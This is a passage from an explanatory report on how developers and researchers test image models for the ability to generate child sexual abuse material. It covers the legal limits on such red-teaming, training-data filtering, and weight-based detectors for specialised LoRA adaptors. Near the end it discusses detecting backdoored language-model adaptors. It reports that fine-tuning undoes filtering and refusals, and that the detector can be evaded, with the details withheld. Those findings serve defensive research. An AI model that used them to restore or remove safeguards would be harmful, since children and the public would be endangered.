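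Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal law that would protect companies from prosecution for this kind of red-teaming. The Department of Justice could also publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, or the president could issue an executive order with the same effect. But a later administration could reverse either one. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not scale.

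The main objection to a protected status is that offenders might pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude most impostors, but it would also exclude independent researchers unless a company hired them. She has also met political resistance from people who see any protection as a favour to large technology companies.

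### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

The UK has a legal basis for authorised testing, but the scheme does not appear to be operating yet. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that existing law blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce CSAM, or exposes them to significant legal risk if they try. As a result, developers can't tell when a safeguard has failed or check that a fix has worked.

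Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to create defences for authorised testers. These defences can cover testing whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether anyone could use it for that purpose. The government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and helps remove CSAM online.

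Section 111 of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only allows the minister to create a defence for testers through regulations. Testers have no defence until the minister makes those regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. No such regulations appear to have been made as of December 2026, so a British company that generated CSAM in a test would still be subject to the law that the memorandum describes as an obstacle.

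The regulations may set conditions and fees, allow the minister to suspend a tester, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament would approve the general rules but not each authorisation, so the government could add testers quickly. The government would choose the testers in advance, which deals with the American worry about impostors. Researchers without an authorisation could still be prosecuted, and a British authorisation would not protect a company's staff from US federal law.

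Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to the government's factsheet, the offence targets people who specialise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

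Section 72 was not in force in August 2026. According to the factsheet, published in May, the specialised models were still legal in the UK at that time. Once the offence is in force, a tester could commit it by storing such a model, even without producing an image. The tester would then need either an authorisation under the testing scheme or one of the Act's defences, such as preventing or investigating crime. This affects anyone who hopes to examine a suspect model's weights instead of its output.

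### Germany and the European Union

Section 184b of Germany's Criminal Code covers realistic depictions as well as recordings of real abuse, so possessing a lifelike AI-generated image can be a crime. The section exempts possession that serves only state tasks, work agreed with a public authority, or official or professional duties. A developer might argue that safety testing is a professional duty, but the exemption does not mention safety testing, and few companies would want to be the first to argue this in court.

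The European Union's ban on AI-generated CSAM, which applies from 2 December 2026, gives developers a stronger reason to find out what their models can produce, but it doesn't by itself give them a lawful way to test them.

### What the 1.5 million reports count

Since developers publish so little about testing, much of the public evidence on AI-related CSAM comes from reports of suspected abuse. In the United States, companies and members of the public send these reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but most of the 2025 reports don't concern AI-generated images.

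| Reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submitted by Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | Over 145,000 |
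| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Some link to generative AI, but the use is unclear | Over 133,000 |

Amazon's reports came from scans that compared training data for its AI models with a database of known CSAM. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes Amazon as saying that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* attributes the confusion to NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single "Generative AI" box for both training data and a model's output.

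It is also unclear how many of Amazon's files were really CSAM. The Stanford commentary describes all the reports as flagging known material. But according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon says it deliberately set a broad threshold that produces a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC says the reports contained no information it could act on.

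Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 reports in 2025, roughly six times the total for 2024. The other categories in the table add up to only about 330,000, though rounding in the two largest figures could explain the difference. The sixfold rise is an uncertain measure of misuse because NCMEC added an option to flag AI-generated files only in October 2023. The 2024 total may also include some of Amazon's reports, since Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company saying it set up its reporting channel that year.

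Other counts suggest that the growth is real. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The British factsheet gives this as a rise of 26,385%, which implies only about 13 videos the year before. Companies also fail to label most of the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies flagged just over 11,000.

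The categories of reports matter more to a safety tester than the total. Of the 1.5 million reports, over 7,000, or less than half a percent, concern people who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. At least 175,000 involve a file that a user uploaded or altered, which a test that uses only text prompts would miss. The counts don't measure how easily a particular model produces the material, because they also depend on how many people use each service and how carefully the company looks for it.

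### Inferring a capability from lawful substitutes

Thorn suggests, as Mithani describes, that a model that can depict children and can also depict nude adults should be able to produce sexual images of children, because image models can combine concepts they learned from separate pictures. A tester can check the first two abilities separately without producing CSAM.

The two results don't determine how often a model would succeed at the combination. Suppose it depicts a child in 95% of attempts and a nude adult in 90%. Multiplying the rates gives 86%, but a request for both is a different input, and the model might fail every time or succeed more than 86% of the time.

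The inference overstates the risk when a model has both abilities but combines them badly. It also overstates the risk of a service whose filters block the combined request but allow each separate one, because testers would be measuring the model without the safeguards that users face.

Testers understate the risk when they treat a negative result as proof of safety. A model that doesn't depict children on a few ordinary prompts might do so on others, or after further training. Checks with text prompts also don't measure a model's ability to alter an uploaded photograph. And the separate checks could give the same results for a model specialised to produce CSAM as for the ordinary model it came from.

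The last case shows that the substitute distinguishes poorly between models. Most general image models that allow nudity will pass both checks, so the result doesn't help a tester rank them or identify those that offenders have adapted. It is more useful during development, when a company can treat it as a warning not to train one model on both kinds of image.

A better substitute is to test how well a model combines two harmless concepts. Testers can measure an actual success rate, and reviewers can look at the images without harm. It is hard to choose a pair that is about as difficult to combine as the unlawful one, because nobody can lawfully measure that difficulty.

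### Removing children from the training data

Child-safety organisations recommend removing images of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations. Removing only CSAM isn't enough, because a model could still combine the two subjects. Earlier research found that models need a critical number of examples of a concept before they can combine it with others, which suggested that removing most images of children might be enough.

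*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering with a lawful substitute, images of children wearing glasses. The researchers removed children from the training data. Glasses stood in for sexual content, which this defense leaves in the data. They chose to filter out children because "child" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition of "child" includes paintings and partial views of a body, since a model could learn a child's shape from a sculpture and combine it with the texture of skin.

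They first compared more than 20 automatic ways to detect children in pictures and captions. The best method found 94% of the children. If a collection of a billion images included 50 million of children, it would miss 3 million of them. The best methods also needed a lot of computing power.

The team then trained image models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public collections, CC3M and LAION-Face. The models had the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.x, which is popular among offenders. Following common practice, the team trained only the part that turns a text description into an image and reused existing components for the rest. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses, how old the child looked, and whether the picture looked like a photograph.

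To measure protection, the team asked how many attempts a person would need. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The measure Q is the smallest number of attempts for which the chance of at least one success reaches a chosen level. At a level of 95%, Q is 11 if a quarter of attempts succeed and 299 if one in a hundred does. A good defence for a closed model should make Q very large.

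Filtering raised the number of attempts needed, but at most 12 were needed for a high probability of success. The children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, so filtering changed what the models had learned. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods give closed models limited protection.

That limited protection may be more useful on a monitored service than it appears from the number. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others. A person who needs 3 attempts escapes detection 12.5% of the time, while one who needs 12 escapes about 0.02% of the time. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real attempts resemble one another, but filtering still gives the company's other safeguards more chances to work.

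Open models have no such service around them, and anyone can download and change their weights. Further training brought the number of attempts back to roughly that of an unfiltered model and reduced the difference in age to two years. The team also showed that further training can restore a concept even after perfect filtering, so a better detector would not solve the problem. To protect an open model, a developer would have to make restoring the ability about as much work as training a model from scratch, and current models are far from that.

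Filtering also made the models worse at harmless tasks. They had more trouble depicting playgrounds, and struggled more to depict young women when prompted with "woman" or "mother". In earlier work, developers removed all pictures of people and then could not get the model to depict a person. That approach seems to prevent direct misuse, but few users would want such a model. Removing sexual content instead has not worked reliably, since versions of Stable Diffusion trained without the most explicit images could still produce sexual pictures.

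The experiment with glasses may overstate or understate the risk. Glasses are a small addition to a face, so a model may combine them with a child more easily than it would sexual content, which involves the whole body. However, commercial developers train on far larger collections, where the same detector would miss many more pictures of children. The result is good evidence that imperfect filtering doesn't stop a model from combining concepts, but the figure of 12 attempts applies only to these models and this pair of concepts.

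### Open problems and text models

Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems, five each on building, releasing and maintaining models. The first is how far partial cleaning of training data can guarantee that a model is unable to depict CSAM. The results of the glasses experiment are discouraging for current methods. Other problems include how to automate and standardise model assessments, and how outside auditors can check a company's safeguards.

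Some of these problems exist because the usual solution requires the forbidden data. For instance, methods for making a model resist further training on a harmful task often need examples of that task. Methods for erasing a concept make its removal only probable, but Kale and colleagues argue that if developers discover CSAM in training data after release, they need a strict guarantee that it no longer affects the output. Retraining from scratch would provide that guarantee, but it would be prohibitively expensive.

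The team calls for audits that involve no images, and says no one has yet explored using a model's internals to check whether the model can produce child sexual abuse material. Tests that read a model's weights are one possible approach.

Most of the list was written with image models in mind, and the problems carry over to text models unevenly.

| Problem | How far it applies to text models |
|---|---|
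| Cleaning training data and erasing concepts | Largely, though a text model can learn about abuse from news, law and medicine, which developers want to keep |
| Stopping two harmless concepts from combining | Partly, since a model that writes about both subjects can usually join them, and refusal has to prevent it |
| Detecting harmful prompts and outputs | Fully, including the shortage of realistic examples |
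| Protecting reviewers | Largely, because written accounts of abuse can also be distressing |
| Watermarks and protection for users' photographs | Hardly at all |
| Preventing misuse of agents and generated code | Mainly a text-model problem |

The law allows more testing of text than of images. The federal definition quoted in Lee's opinion covers a "visual depiction" of a minor, so a written reply is not CSAM under it, although obscenity law can still apply. Developers can therefore send a text model harmful requests and grade its answers, but they have no equally direct test for images. The child-safety scores in their system cards come from these text tests.

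Text also carries legal risk in some countries. In the UK, possessing written guidance on how to abuse children sexually is a crime, and the Act lets ministers grant testers a defence to this offence, among others. In a letter to Lord Davies detailing government amendments (2025), the minister Lord Hanson explained that the government had widened the testing power to cover harms such as advice on grooming. A British tester who obtained such advice from a chatbot could face much the same difficulty as one who tested an image model.

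Kale and colleagues write that criminals have not yet adopted AI agents for child sexual exploitation, but warn that an agent able to build relationships could carry out extortion, and that a model could write software for making fake nude images. Testing for these uses is awkward because the test material would itself be harmful, even where it is legal. If a text model can operate an image generator, a test could also produce illegal images, so testers would have to disconnect the generator before they could lawfully check whether the model refuses to pass on a harmful request.

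## Can a model's internals replace its outputs in such tests?

Testers can sometimes examine an image model's internals to work out what it was specialised to depict, without generating a picture. In *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues from MIT, Boston University and Thorn tried this on 126 LoRA adaptors specialised for CSAM and detected all of them. Their method estimates what kind of images an adaptor was trained on, which is a narrower question than what the resulting model can depict.

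### Judging an adaptor by its training

A LoRA adaptor changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones, ΔW = BA. If the original matrix is 1,000 by 1,000 and the adaptor has rank 8, B and A together hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in the original. People can therefore train adaptors with little compute and share them as small files. CivitAI, a large hosting platform, reports that users train hundreds of thousands of adaptors in a single month, far too many for anyone to test by prompting.

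Uploaders' descriptions are a poor substitute. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) examined 63,288 image adaptors on one platform and found detailed training records in only about a fifth. Uploaders can also omit or falsify these records.

Suriyakumar and colleagues label each adaptor y = 1 if it was trained directly on images from the prohibited category and y = 0 otherwise. The tester must predict y from only the adaptor and the base model. An earlier image-free method still needs a few pictures of the target concept, which rules it out for CSAM.

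### Gaussian probing step by step

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, usually guided by a prompt. Gaussian probing uses the same process without a prompt:

1. Load the adaptor into the base model.
2. Draw random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, in the form the model normally starts from.
3. Run the model for 30 denoising steps and record the activations at chosen layers each time.
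4. Average the activations over the steps, repeat with more noise inputs and average again.
5. Give the resulting list of numbers to a linear classifier trained on adaptors with known labels.

In its simplest form, the list of numbers for an adaptor Δ is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ; νⱼ)

where νⱼ is one of m noise inputs, T is the number of steps and Hₜ is the activations at step t. Suppose a tester records a single activation over two steps. One noise input gives 1.0 and 1.4, and another gives 0.6 and 1.0. Their averages are 1.2 and 0.8, so Φ is 1.0. If the base model without the adaptor gives 0.7, the adaptor has shifted this activation by 0.3. The paper calls the noise inputs "probes", but they are inputs, not classifiers like the probes that monitor user requests.

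The model works on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder would turn the result into a picture, but the researchers never run the decoder. In an MIT News article by Adam Zewe, Suriyakumar says they never run the model "all the way to the end". But by the last few steps, the compressed version may already contain most of a picture, and a court could ask whether that counts as an image.

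Other researchers adjust their random inputs until the classes are as easy to separate as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to, because the adjusted inputs might make the model generate CSAM, and searching for them could be evidence of intent.

### Why averaging over noise reveals a change

Each activation depends on both the adaptor and the noise. If the adaptor changes the weights only slightly, its effect is roughly linear:

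Hₜ(Δ; ν) ≈ Hₜ(0; ν) + Jₜ(ν) Δ

Here Hₜ(0; ν) is the base model's response to the same noise, and Jₜ(ν) is that response's sensitivity to each weight. Averaged over many noise inputs, the base model's response becomes a constant shared by every adaptor. The remaining differences come from the average of Jₜ(ν) Δ, which is the adaptor's typical effect on the computation. Even a large weight change has little effect on this average if it barely affects the activations.

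Suppose the activation in the example varies between noise inputs with a standard deviation of 1. With 4 inputs, the standard error of the average is 0.5, which would hide a shift of 0.3. With 1,024 inputs, it falls to 0.03. The researchers also use the same noise for every adaptor, so much of the random variation cancels when the classifier compares adaptors. This may be why very few inputs were enough in one of their later tests.

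The average provably converges as m grows, but experiments are needed to show whether harmful and harmless adaptors have different averages. An adaptor that acts only when the prompt contains a particular word might have little effect on a run without a prompt.

### The controlled study

The team first trained its own adaptors for three image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev, which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model, it trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. The ordinary images came from public collections of photographs and art, and the adult images from three datasets. The team chose the rank, learning rate, number of training steps and other settings at random, so that these could not reveal which type of image an adaptor was trained on. It used 1,024 noise inputs per adaptor.

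For comparison, they built a classifier on the raw weights, using a random projection to compress each layer's changes into 256 numbers. When the training and test adaptors came from the same datasets, both methods separated the two classes almost perfectly. The harder test held out all of one ordinary dataset and one adult dataset. Both methods still did well. The raw weights scored higher on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and Gaussian probing scored higher on SDXL.

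The near-perfect scores are surprising because some of these adaptors had barely been trained. Each was trained for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, so if the team chose these numbers equally often, about a quarter of the adaptors had only one step of training. Such an adaptor would hardly change the pictures a model makes. The classifiers may therefore detect the direction in which training pushed the model well before the model gains any new ability.

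### Recognising the dataset instead of the content

A classifier on raw weights can do well without detecting sexual content, because pictures in one dataset share a style, a source and a way of cropping, and training leaves traces of these in the weights. To check for this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell pairs of datasets apart. A method that responds only to sexual content should separate an ordinary dataset from an adult one, but not two ordinary datasets or two adult ones.

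The raw weights separated datasets whether or not they belonged to the same class. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing accurately separated datasets from different classes but was close to chance on datasets from the same class. On SDXL, it seemed to use information about both the class and the dataset. The team concludes that the raw weights scored higher because they were recognising datasets.

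This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Holding out a whole dataset should lower the score of a classifier that only recognises datasets, unless the held-out dataset resembles a training dataset in style. The pairwise test shows that the raw weights contain information about the dataset, but not that the classifier used that information when it scored higher.

Gaussian probing can also detect much more than sexual content. When Africa and colleagues reproduced it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it distinguished adaptors for birds, scenes, textures and four other subjects with an average AUROC of 0.986. Most of these subjects each came from a separate dataset, so the score may partly reflect differences between the datasets. The controlled study may have found so little difference between its collections because most of them were broad mixtures.

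A test on about 1,000 SDXL adaptors from CivitAI revealed another shortcut. Adaptors for adult content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and a higher median learning rate. A classifier that saw only the size of each layer's changes did about as well as the one that used raw weights. The researchers then made every layer's changes the same size in the test adaptors. The raw-weight classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This test covers only one kind of manipulation, and the researchers ask others to look for more.

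### What "100 percent" means

For the main test, the researchers used about 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from CivitAI. They accessed adaptors specialised for CSAM through authorised organisations, which kept the files. The researchers did not possess or train any of these adaptors themselves.

| Base model | CSAM adaptors | Noise inputs per adaptor | Missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
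|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 512 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | 0 | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the sample sizes, assuming the adaptors are independent. With only 18 adaptors, a method that misses one in seven would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. If several adaptors came from the same makers, the real uncertainty is larger.

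The method had 100% recall for these adaptors, which Zewe's article describes as "100 percent accurate", but it also raised false alarms. On the two Stable Diffusion models, it classed fewer than 1% of ordinary adaptors as CSAM. On FLUX, the paper's text gives 4.21% for ordinary adaptors and 1.90% for adult ones, but a caption gives 2% to 4% for adult ones. Some of the adult adaptors classed as CSAM may really contain it, so not all of them are necessarily errors.

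As with harmful requests, most alarms would be false if harmful adaptors are rare. If 1 in 1,000 uploads were specialised for CSAM and the method flagged 2% of the rest, it would flag about 20 other adaptors for every harmful one. A platform can't check a flagged adaptor by generating pictures, but it could compare the adaptor with its description, refuse the upload or refer it to an authorised organisation.

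The CSAM adaptors may also differ from CivitAI's in ways that confound the results, such as the software their makers used. Readers can't check this because the paper withholds, for good reason, where the CSAM adaptors came from. Gaussian probing should be less sensitive to such differences than raw weights, which reached an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.87 on the comparisons with CSAM, but the check for dataset identity used adult and ordinary images. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the classes are separable in this data, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

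The choice of layers also affects recall. Some adaptors change only the text encoder, the part that reads the prompt. In the controlled study on Stable Diffusion 1.5, combining activations from the text encoder and the image network raised recall by 28 percentage points over the better of the two alone.

### Reading the leading singular vectors

Africa and colleagues skip the activations and read an adaptor's weight changes directly. They start from a simplified adaptor that adds one output direction w whenever the input matches a cue a:

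ΔW = γ w aᵀ, so ΔW x = γ (a · x) w

Suppose γ = 1, w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 1). The input (1, 0) then produces 2w, and the input (0, 1) produces w. Doubling γ doubles both results without changing their direction. Real adaptors add several directions at once. The leading left singular vector, u₁, is the output direction along which the matrix acts most strongly, and in the simplified case it is w.

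The researchers computed u₁ for 16 matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, joined the results into a list of 12,480 numbers, and gave the list to a simple classifier. They trained 957 harmless adaptors on seven kinds of subject. They used age as a stand-in for the child-related part of CSAM, training 300 adaptors on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. The scores below are AUROCs from their experiments.

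| | Gaussian probing | Leading singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Work per adaptor | 30,720 denoising steps on a GPU | Linear algebra on an ordinary processor |
| Age (3 groups) | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| Animal genus | 0.860 | 0.987 |
| Seven subjects | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| CSAM adaptors tested | 126, by Suriyakumar and colleagues | None |

The comparison somewhat favours the singular vectors, because Africa and colleagues recorded activations only at the middle of the network for Gaussian probing, while Suriyakumar and colleagues found that combining layers works better. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and combining them raised the score on the seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995. A platform could therefore scan every upload with the singular vectors and use Gaussian probing where it has the resources.

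The dataset a picture comes from affects this method as well. A bird detector trained and tested on two collections together scored 0.957. When it was trained on birds from one collection and tested on birds from the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection was used for training. The detector had learned something about birds, but part of its original score came from the source of the pictures.

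The age detector's low confidence on other adaptors is harder to interpret. On 627 adaptors for unrelated subjects such as textures and scenes, it never gave any age group a probability above 0.7, which is what a platform would want. Its probabilities were similarly low on 100 adaptors trained on people without age labels. Africa and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector responds to age and not to faces in general. But those people presumably fell into some age group, so the detector may have failed to recognise age outside the collection it was trained on.

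Two further tests are more encouraging. In 270 adaptors trained on mixtures of adults and children, the detector's estimate for "child" rose steadily with the share of children. It passed the midpoint only when that share reached about 55%, so a cut-off at the midpoint would miss adaptors trained on a substantial minority of children. Another 60 adaptors depicted a given age only when the prompt contained a special word. The detector still identified the child group with an AUROC of 0.96, but its AUROC for youths was only 0.68. The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for an AUROC is 0.5, so the result for youths is weaker than it appears.

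The main gap is that the detector has never been trained or tested on an adaptor that combines children with sexual content. A detector for children alone would also flag adaptors for family portraits or picture books. The researchers say their results on harmless substitutes don't guarantee that the method would work on CSAM. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector and withheld the details.

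### Base models and combined adaptors

Both methods examine what an adaptor adds, so neither shows what an unmodified base model can do. If a base model can already produce CSAM, an adaptor for watercolour landscapes will rightly pass the test, but the combined model can still produce CSAM. Gaussian probing could run on a base model, but training a classifier would require many base models with known labels, and there are far fewer base models than adaptors. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

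Models can also gain an ability that no single training set would give them. In the conference version of their paper, Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses. The models could then depict blond people with glasses, although no training picture showed both. Similarly, two adaptors trained on lawful images could give a model an unlawful ability when someone loads them together. A perfect classifier would pass both adaptors, because the correct label for each is 0.

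A platform could run Gaussian probing on the combined model, but it can't know which adaptors people will combine, and a thousand adaptors form 499,500 pairs. The label also doesn't fit a pair, because nobody trained the pair on prohibited images. Singular vectors have a related problem when someone merges two adaptors into one file, because the leading direction may describe only the stronger adaptor. Africa and colleagues suggest reading several directions, but stress that their theory concerns which directions a tester can identify, not what the merged model can generate.

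A classifier also recognises only the categories it was trained on. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for an adaptor's subject without naming it in advance. The method looks for prompts that align with the inputs the adaptor responds to most strongly, then generates pictures from a shortlist to see which subject it learned. For CSAM, testers would have to stop before generating pictures, so they would have a list of prompts that suggest the adaptor's subject but no lawful way to confirm it.

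### Signatures and features

Gaussian probing and singular vectors both produce one list of numbers, called a signature, for a whole adaptor file. A feature such as 1M/954062 has a separate reading for each word, even though the weights stay the same.

A signature can be evidence that someone trained an adaptor on prohibited pictures, but it doesn't show which prompts would make the model produce such pictures. A feature's activation shows that a subject is present in an input, which isn't evidence of how anyone trained the model. The warning that a feature's existence reveals little about danger applies less to signatures, because almost every large language model represents drugs and fraud, while there is no reason for most adaptors to move a model towards CSAM.

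Signatures are also harder to interpret than features. Testers can read the texts that activate a feature and correct its label. Gaussian probing produces a list of numbers with no example texts, so testers have to rely on controls like the held-out datasets to find out what the classifier has learned.

### Could the approach work on language models?

Language models start from text, not noise, so testers need another neutral input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that comparing a model's activations before and after further training reveals what that training was about, even on the first few words of unrelated text. *Delta Activations* (2025) builds a signature from the average change in activations on generic instructions. Training on two datasets together shifted the activations by roughly the sum of the shifts from training on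 each separately. If this holds for adaptors, testers could estimate a pair's signature without running the pair, though they would still have to interpret the signature.

Neutral inputs may give a weaker signal. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared models before and after training on a word-guessing game. The training changed activations three to five times as much on prompts about the game as on neutral ones. But a larger change is not always more informative. *Delta Activations* found that prompts on a specialised subject made different models harder to tell apart.

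Weights are informative for language models too. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) looks for adaptors with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. Its classifier uses 20 statistics per adaptor, and the paper reports 100% accuracy on unseen adaptors for three model families. These statistics describe the size and shape of a weight change more than its subject, so the classifier could be using a shortcut like the one in CivitAI's adaptors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the leading singular vectors of the weight changes and measures how closely the activations on each input match them. This uses a signature of the whole model to produce a reading for each request, much as a feature does.

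Testers need signatures less for text, because they can lawfully grade a model's answers on most subjects. Signatures would mainly help them decide which of many modified models to question first, or find behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger. For most subjects, testers can also train their own harmful models as examples, so they could build much larger test sets than the 126 CSAM adaptors.

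The harder problem is that further training may not give a language model any new information about the harmful subject. The base model may already contain the information needed to make a drug, and the training may only stop it refusing, much as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A signature might then show that someone had weakened the refusals, but testers would still have to prompt the model to find out what information it can provide.
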